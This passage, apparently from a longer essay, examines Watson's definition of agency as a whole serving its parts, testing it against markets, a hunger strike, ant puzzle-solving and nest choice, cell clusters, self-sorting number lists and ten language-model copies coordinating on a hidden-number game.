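If 90% of the cells are sterile, *p* is 0.1. This reduces the growth rate by 50% for an organism of 100 cells, 25% for one of 10,000 and 16.7% for one of a million. A larger organism goes through more doublings between rounds of reproduction, so it loses its sterile cells less often.

These figures show how much the result depends on what we add up. In the organism of a million cells, nine out of ten cells leave no long-term descendants, so the organism does very badly if we count how many parts succeed. But the lineage grows only a sixth more slowly, and the sterile cells need only make up for that difference, for example by helping the organism survive. A colony of clones could easily score well by growth rate and badly by the number of members that reproduce.

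### Alone, in a crowd or as before

Watson describes the baseline in several ways. He sometimes compares a system with its previous organisation and sometimes with a disorganised colony. He also compares what the parts achieve together with what they achieved as individuals, before they formed any relationships. To see how much the choice matters, take some invented numbers and suppose a cell in a certain body has an average of five living descendants after a month.

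| Baseline | Descendants of an average cell | Score of the body | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cell alone with plenty of food | 10 | −5 | Would a cell do better if it left? |
| A crowded, disordered colony | 3 | +2 | Does the organisation help cells that have to live together? |
| An earlier, simpler body | 6 | −1 | Did the latest change help the cells? |

The three scores don't contradict one another, but a critic and a defender of the body could each pick the one that suits them.

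Comparing parts in a whole with isolated parts is hard because parts change once they live in a whole. Bourrat and colleagues give the example of yeast that grows in snowflake-shaped clusters after scientists selected it for settling quickly in liquid. Round cells do best alone, while long cells do best in a cluster because more of them fit into it. A long cell taken out of the cluster does worse than its round ancestors did alone. If we use that cell for comparison, the cluster looks good partly because it has made its cells worse at living alone. Comparing the clustered cells with their round ancestors avoids this problem, but then the parts differ as well as their organisation.

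Biologists can try to measure how cells would do alone by shaking the liquid to prevent clusters from forming, or by engineering mutants that cannot form them. According to Bourrat and colleagues, nobody has yet established how relevant such measurements are.

A disordered colony can be too low a baseline. Watson allows the disorganised state to be arbitrary, and most arbitrary arrangements of a complicated system work so badly that almost any whole that works at all would do better. The conscripting army scored below zero when we compared it with life at home. It would probably score well above zero if we compared it with the same soldiers in random jobs, with cooks flying the planes and recruits handling the explosives.

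The comparison also has to be fair, and Bourrat and colleagues insist that we can compare the fitness of two things only over the same period and in the same surroundings. If one of two identical plants produces more seeds because it gets more resources, that doesn't make it fitter. Watson's comparison of long-lived bodies on dry land with colonies of single-celled organisms doesn't hold the surroundings fixed. He could reply that bringing cells onto land is one of the things a body does for them. Bourrat and colleagues allow this reply, since they treat surroundings that depend on an organism's type as part of what that type produces.

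Even if we know how the baseline parts are connected, we may not know how they behave. In the four-part network, the parts learned their links under a rule that the most favourable flip always goes first. Those links bring a gain of 0.25 under that rule, but they would bring 1.0 if the parts took turns at random, because the unorganised parts then do worse. For a model, we should use the rule the parts actually follow, both before and after the change, but we would have to guess the rule for a colony of cells that never existed.

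We can avoid these guesses by looking at what the parts can do instead of how many descendants they leave. Cyanobacteria are bacteria that live by photosynthesis, and some can also turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that makes ammonia, so one cell cannot do both at the same time. A group can do both if different cells specialise. Bourrat and colleagues propose this kind of escape from a trade-off as a marker of a new kind of individual. It resembles Watson's idea that the parts of an agent behave as if the constraints on them had eased, although here the constraint is within each cell, not between cells. We can detect such an escape without calculating a total, but we can't use it to measure the degree of agency.

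### Should a market count as an agent?

A measure of agency can still be useful despite the objections so far. Body mass index also depends on choices about what to measure and how to combine the measurements, and it is useful to anyone who knows those choices. If we state the parts, their goals, the scale and the baseline, other people can check the score or recalculate it with different choices. The measure fails only when the parts share no common scale, because then there is no total to calculate. A definition of agency also has to give the right answer in clear cases.

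Watson's requirement that detours suit the particular landscape excludes cooling metal, whose detours are random. The masses and springs of Buckley and colleagues meet the requirement, though nothing in the system is alive and nobody has selected or designed it to solve problems. Watson can say that agency is a matter of degree, with no threshold, and that this system has only slightly more than none, but many biologists would say it is not an agent at all.

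Traffic lights are a designed case. An engineer who knows a junction well can time the lights so that every driver gets across sooner on average. The drivers accept a short wait for a faster journey, and the timing suits this particular junction. The lights therefore pass the test that the cooling metal failed, but it would be odd to call the drivers and the lights together an agent.

Watson could exclude the traffic lights by counting only systems whose parts can acquire their organisation themselves. He thinks an agent whose intelligence someone has to design in is of little use to biology. But suppose drivers at another junction gradually work out the same pattern of waiting and going without an engineer. Only the second junction would then count as an agent, even though both run identically. Whether a system is an agent would depend on its past, as it does on the selection view, and not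 only on how well its present organisation serves its parts.

The restriction also does not exclude every designed system. Buckley and colleagues point out that brains and machine learning systems both learn by mechanisms that natural selection or a designer produced for that purpose. If we excluded every system with such a mechanism, we would have to exclude animals with brains. If we require only that a system learn its particular connections, both brains and machine learning systems qualify.

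A market is harder to exclude, because it can arise without a designer. Suppose Fay has apples and wants bread, Gus has bread and wants cheese, and Hana has cheese and wants apples. Each values the food they have at 1, the food they want at 3 and the remaining food at 0. No two of them will swap, because one would end up with a food they value at 0, so their total value stays at 3.

Now suppose they all accept coins, and Fay has one. She buys the bread from Gus, Gus uses the coin to buy the cheese from Hana, and Hana uses it to buy the apples from Fay. Everyone has what they wanted, the total is 9, and Fay has her coin back. Gus and Hana each gave up something useful for a coin they could not eat, which is a small case of delayed gratification.

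Using coins changes how the three relate to one another and lets each of them meet their goals better. The market therefore has a positive score, and it also meets the stricter condition that every member gains. Watson would probably accept this, since he regards a network of self-interested agents that adjust their links as more of an agent than its members. But the market has no apparent goal apart from the traders' goals. If Fay started wanting cheese, nothing about the market would push her back towards bread. The score shows that the market is useful to its members, but the claim that the market acts needs a further argument.

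### Aims that the parts do not share

The definition can also miss agents. The conscripting army scores below zero, yet it may plan a campaign, find a way around a blocked road and deceive its enemy. An opposing general who didn't treat it as an agent would risk losing the war. We can raise the score by choosing a worse baseline, but the general's reason for treating the army as an agent doesn't depend on how its soldiers would fare in another arrangement.

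The same problem arises within a single person. Suppose a woman goes on hunger strike to free a prisoner. Her cells starve, so the strike is a failure if we judge it only by what it does for them. If she has no children and the prisoner is not a relative, the strike does not spread her genes either. Yet she is clearly pursuing a goal, and if the guards stop her from speaking to journalists, she will smuggle out a letter. *Mind Everywhere* adopts William James's view of intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and her behaviour is intelligent by that standard.

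Watson can reply that his definition applies to an organisation, not to a single act. Over her lifetime, the woman's body has probably served her cells much better than a disordered colony would have, so she still scores high. An organisation that generally helps its parts may sometimes produce behaviour that harms them, just as an insect's usually successful way of finding water sometimes leads it to a car bonnet. This reply still counts her as an agent, but only by treating the strike as a kind of malfunction. It would be strange if her digestion and immune system made her an agent while her most determined action counted against her being one.

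The market and the hunger strike are therefore more serious problems than any dispute about baselines. They give us good reason to reject the claim that being an agent is the same as serving one's parts, because a whole can serve its parts without having an aim, and can have an aim that doesn't serve them. They don't show that the score is wrong, since the coins do help the three traders and the hunger strike does harm the woman's cells. Those are the right answers if we want to know how much an organisation does for its parts, but we need another way to find out what the woman is trying to achieve.

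## Measured comparisons of groups with their members

Researchers can directly compare a group with its members if both can attempt the same task. Such tasks are rare because a whole and its parts usually face different problems. For example, no puzzle suits both a brain and a single neuron. Animal groups are easier to compare with their members, since an ant can carry a small load alone or a large insect with others. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* therefore proposes puzzles that researchers could give to either individuals or groups, and that matter to the animals at every group size.

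Watson's scale measures whether the members of a group meet their own goals better in that group than in some other arrangement. Showing that a colony solves a maze better than a single ant does not by itself establish this, because the ants' own goals may differ from the colony's. For each experiment, we therefore have to check whether the researchers counted the group's success or its members'.

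### Ants and people with a T-shaped load

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle in different sizes. They had to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers connected by narrow slits. The T fits through only after an indirect series of turns, and the most obvious first move fails. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some groups of people wore masks and sunglasses and did not speak or gesture, so that they could communicate only by pulling on handles, roughly as ants do.

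The writer Marco Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, summarises how often each kind of solver succeeded.

| Solver | Success |
|---|---|
| One ant | Very few ever solved it |
| About 7 ants | About half |
| About 80 ants | All, given enough tries |
| One person | About 60% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| Group of people, silent | About 17% in fewer than 13 attempts |
| Group of people, talking | About 75% in fewer than 13 attempts |

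The ants improve in groups although none of them understands the puzzle. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just grabbed the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then whichever way the load is moving. One newcomer can turn a load carried by seven ants but not one carried by 80. A large group therefore keeps its direction and slides the T along a wall until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as the group's short-term memory. Silent groups of people quickly agreed on the most obvious move, which was usually wrong.

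Some of a group's advantage may come simply from having more solvers. If six people each tried the puzzle separately with a 60% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.4⁶, or 99.6%, of the time. The talking groups succeeded 75% of the time. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* similarly says that they did about as well as their average member and worse than their best. To make the same comparison for ants, we would need the exact success rate of a single ant. If it were 2%, at least one of seven separate ants would succeed 13% of the time, and at least one of 80 would succeed 80% of the time. Small groups would then have gained a lot from working together, and large groups less than the table suggests.

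A later experiment from the same laboratory bears on Watson's requirement that an agent's detours suit the particular landscape. Popular Science reports that the researchers scaled the load's weight to the number of ants and varied the difficulty of the maze. Nearly all groups solved the easy mazes, but larger groups were much more efficient in the hard ones. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the laboratory, said that anyone could solve an easy maze by tilting and shaking it until the load fell out. Watson would not count such a solution as agency, just as he does not count the cooling of a metal. In the hard mazes, simulations did well only if they included some of the ants' own properties, and the researchers had to tune them for each maze, whereas the ants seemed to use the same rules everywhere.

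In all these experiments, the score is the load's progress. The T smelled of food but was not food, so neither the ants nor their colony gained anything by delivering it. We could say that each ant's goal is to get the load to the nest, in which case all the ants holding it succeed or fail together. The large group then seems good for its members, but only if each of them would otherwise have been struggling with a T of her own. An ant that would instead have found a crumb and carried it home may have done better alone. The human volunteers presumably wanted to solve the puzzle, and by that goal a silent group scores below zero compared with its members working separately.

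Ants can also help to move a load without touching it. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that some ants remove small debris from the path between a large piece of food and the nest, and the load then arrives sooner. The measured benefit is the colony's faster delivery. The ants that clear the path need not know about the load, and we cannot assume that an ant that doesn't know about it has the goal of delivering it.

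### Choosing a nest

When an ant colony needs a new home, scouts inspect possible nests and recruit other ants to the ones they accept. The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt gave such choices to whole colonies and to single ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises their findings. Single ants, but not colonies, are susceptible to choice overload, in which having many options makes a decision worse, and to decoys, which are inferior options that change an animal's preference between two others.

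In a later study with other colleagues, however, Sasaki found that colonies outperformed single ants when the difference between nests was hard to perceive but did worse when it was easy. A single ant also decides more slowly when two nests are similar than when they are different, while a colony decides faster.

A colony can compare two nests even if no ant does. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* starts from a model in which each ant accepts a nest that meets her threshold and rejects one that does not. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* explains why having more ants helps under such a rule. Suppose two nests have qualities of 0.50 and 0.55, and an ant's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One ant has only a 5% chance of accepting the better nest and rejecting the worse one. Among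 60 ants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and the ants she recruits can lead the colony to choose the better nest.

This calculation does not explain why single ants do better at easy choices. Recruitment may be the reason. If the first few scouts happen to recruit to the worse nest, their recruits may recruit others in turn before the colony discovers the better one.

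In these studies, a colony or a lone worker succeeds if it chooses the nest that the researchers ranked higher. A worker in a colony roughly shares this goal, since she will live in whichever nest the colony chooses. But a worker tested alone is an odd standard of comparison. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* points out that workers rarely decide in isolation and have not evolved to maximise their fitness as solitary animals. A lone worker's mistakes show how her decisions differ from a colony's, but not how much worse off she would be in a badly organised colony.

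### Clusters of cells

Many cells move towards higher concentrations of a chemical. *Collective Signal Processing in Cluster Chemotaxis* describes experiments in which clusters of cells follow such a gradient even when single cells do not. Clusters of lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, can move in the opposite direction to single lymphocytes. This rules out the explanation that the cells just average their separate estimates of the right direction, because averaging would make the estimate more accurate but would not reverse it.

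In another explanation, each cell senses only how much of the chemical is around it, not which way the concentration rises. Suppose three cells in a row sense levels of 10, 11 and 12, and each end cell pulls away from the middle cell with a force equal to the level it senses. The two pulls oppose each other, leaving a net force of 2 towards the higher concentration. On its own, the middle cell would sense a level of 11 and have no way to choose a direction.

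Whether clusters of cells follow a chemical signal better than single cells can depend on the surface they crawl on. Malet-Engra and colleagues found in 2015 that clusters of malignant lymphocytes did follow a signal better. *Switching between individual and collective motility in B lymphocytes* repeated the comparison on two proteins that normally surround cells. On collagen IV, clusters moved further towards the source than single cells. On fibronectin, single cells moved further than they had on collagen IV, and larger clusters made less progress than smaller ones. The gradient in which clusters move best can also depend on their size. In *Collective behaviors of Drosophila-derived retinal progenitors in controlled microenvironments*, small clusters of cells from developing fly eyes moved further and straighter as gradients increased, while large clusters moved further and straighter in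 moderate gradients.

These experiments measure movement towards a source that the researchers chose. If we take a part's goal to be what it normally does, as Watson does, the lymphocytes that reverse direction in a cluster act against their goal. They would move down the gradient by themselves, but the cluster moves up it. The cluster would therefore score well for following the gradient but badly for serving its parts. We could avoid this by taking survival as the cells' goal, but then we would have to count the survivors instead of measuring how far they moved.

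Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, suggest studying cells that join and leave groups during their lives. They consider animal embryos unsuitable because no cell in an animal is an independent agent at any stage. Social amoebae live separately while they have food. When the food runs out, they gather into a slug that crawls as one body, and some of them die to form a stalk that lifts the others as spores. Researchers can therefore study the same cells before and after they form a whole. Cancer offers a similar opportunity because tumour cells can leave a group and form new groups.

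In both cases, what counts as success can differ for the group, its cells and a larger whole. An amoeba that dies in the stalk has failed if success means its own survival, however many spores the stalk lifts. When a cluster of cancer cells reaches new tissue, every cell in it may benefit while the patient is harmed.

### Numbers that sort themselves

An ordinary sorting program looks at a whole list and moves its elements into order. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) instead let each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, move itself. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if the cell is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbour if it is the larger. They also froze some cells so that they could not move by themselves. The self-moving lists ended with fewer errors than lists under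 central control. When other cells could move the frozen ones, the bubble version averaged no errors with one frozen cell and 2.64 with three.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for delayed gratification. They define sortedness as the share of cells that are larger than the cell to their left, counting the first cell as correct. If sortedness falls and then rises again, the delayed gratification is

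*D* = (rise − fall) / fall

Over 100 repetitions of the self-moving bubble sort, *D* averaged 0.24 without frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the list backtracks more when something is in its way, rather than at random. However, the trend also appeared under central control, so it is not evidence that independent parts have formed an agent.

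A list of four shows what such a setback consists of.

| List | Sortedness | Cells with a neighbour out of order | Pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so *D* is 1. But the last column, which counts all pairs, not just neighbours, improves at every step. This is true of every bubble sort, with or without frozen cells, because swapping two out-of-order neighbours corrects that pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. Whether the list delays gratification therefore depends on the cells' goal. There is no setback if the goal is to order the whole list, whereas the first swap is a setback if each cell's goal is only to be in order with its neighbours, since 2 and 3 met that goal before the swap but not after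 it.

In most of these experiments, all the cells followed rules that led to the same order, so a sorted list also gave every cell neighbours that satisfied its rules. Zhang and colleagues then mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that used a different method and sorted downwards. The lists started at about 50% sortedness and settled at 42.5%, 73.73% or 38.31%, depending on which two methods were mixed.

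These figures measure only ascending order, so they do not show how well the cells met their own aims. Suppose that cells 1 and 2 aim for ascending order from left to right, while cells 3 and 4 aim for descending order. The list 1, 2, 3, 4 has a sortedness of 100%, but only 1 and 2 have neighbours that fit their aims. Swapping 3 and 4 lowers the sortedness to 75%, but 3's neighbour then fits its aim too, as does one of 4's two neighbours.

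### Ten language models and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The models did not know the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

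If all ten always guess the same number, the sum is a multiple of ten, so they can never hit a target of 305 and will go back and forth between 300 and 310. To succeed, some of them have to behave differently from the others.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. The models had only the rules, or also a description of a person to play, or both this description and an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his tests calculates

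*S* = *I*(*V*now; *V*next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*next)

*V* is the group's error, the difference between its sum and the target, and *X*ₖ is how far model *k*'s current guess is from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one quantity by knowing another. *S* is positive if the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the total we get by taking each guess separately and adding up the information it provides. This can happen because some information is available only from the guesses in combination, just as we can't tell whether two tossed coins match until we see both.

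After correction for small samples, *S* was typically above zero in all three conditions. This evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5% of them passed the test individually at the 5% level. In a further test, the combined guesses of three models helped predict the next error only in groups whose members were told to think about others. Even in those groups, the third model's guesses added almost no information beyond that from the best pair.

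The three kinds of groups did not differ significantly in how often they hit the target. Riedl did find that groups were more successful when they combined shared information with information that several models provided only jointly, but neither kind of information predicted success alone. He does not claim that ten models do this task better than one. A single model that named the whole sum could halve the range of possible answers after each reply, so the difficulty comes from dividing the task among ten.

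Riedl set the goal, and no model had a goal that conflicted with another's. His method is still useful for comparing an organised group with a disorganised one. He shuffled the records of the guesses in two ways. The first broke the link between each model and its own guesses, and the second shifted each model's guesses in time, which kept its own pattern but removed its coordination with the others. But the shuffled groups never played the game, so we do not know how well they would have done.

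### Testing whether the members gain

Two studies come closer to measuring what members get. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* compared real groups with "virtual groups" made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. Marmosets in real groups were more likely to solve a problem, and solved it faster, mainly because they persevered more, especially after another member had solved a complex task. If each marmoset wanted to solve the problem, the members did better than they would have alone, but the study did not compare them with members of a disordered group. *Copy or collaborate?* uses a computer model of problem-solvers in a network and reports both the best member's payoff and the average payoff. The average is needed because a group can produce one excellent solution while most of its members do no better than before.

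A direct test would fix each member's goal in advance and then change only the organisation. Suppose 64 people form eight groups of eight. Each person gets a private list of ten parcels to deliver in a building. The corridors are too narrow for two people to pass each other, and some parcels are too heavy for one person to carry. The researchers pay each person only for delivering the parcels on their own list. The groups practise for a day and develop habits about who gives way and who helps with heavy parcels.

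Everyone then works with two new lists, once in their practised group and once in a scrambled group of one person from each practised group. Half start in the scrambled group, so that the order favours neither arrangement. The building, the number of people and their individual experience are the same in both, but in the scrambled groups the members' habits do not fit together. The scrambled group is therefore a fairer baseline than a person working alone or a crowd of beginners.

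We subtract the number of parcels each person delivers in the scrambled group from the number they deliver in the practised one. Suppose everyone delivers five parcels in the scrambled groups, while in one practised group six people deliver eight each and the other two deliver three each. The total rises from 40 to 54, an average gain of 1.75 parcels per person. The group scores positively on Watson's scale but fails the condition of unanimous gain, since two people deliver fewer parcels, perhaps because they do most of the waiting.

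The researchers could also time how quickly each group moves a large crate that is on nobody's list, which would be a task for the group, like the ants' T. If practised groups moved the crate faster but delivered no more parcels, the experiment would show that a group's performance can improve without its members becoming more successful.

A third condition could test whether the detours suit the building. In some scrambled groups, a signal would make people wait at random moments, as often as people in the practised groups give way. If random waiting helped just as much, the practised groups would have gained by reducing traffic rather than by knowing when to wait.

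The test has weaknesses. A scrambled group would soon develop habits of its own, so the sessions would have to be short. If all eight groups had learned the same habits, scrambling them would change little, and the experiment would underestimate how much organisation helps. The researchers count only what they pay people for, but people may also want other things. For example, they may start to care about their partners' lists during practice.

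Researchers cannot assign goals to social amoebae, but they can choose a measure before they start. They could label several strains, let some of the starving cells gather normally, and keep others at the same density but prevent them from organising. Counting spores would favour the gathered cells from the start, because these amoebae normally form spores only in groups. A fairer measure would be how many cells of each strain are alive and able to divide when food returns. Researchers would also have to choose when to return the food, since a crowd of separate cells might do better after a day and the spores after a month.
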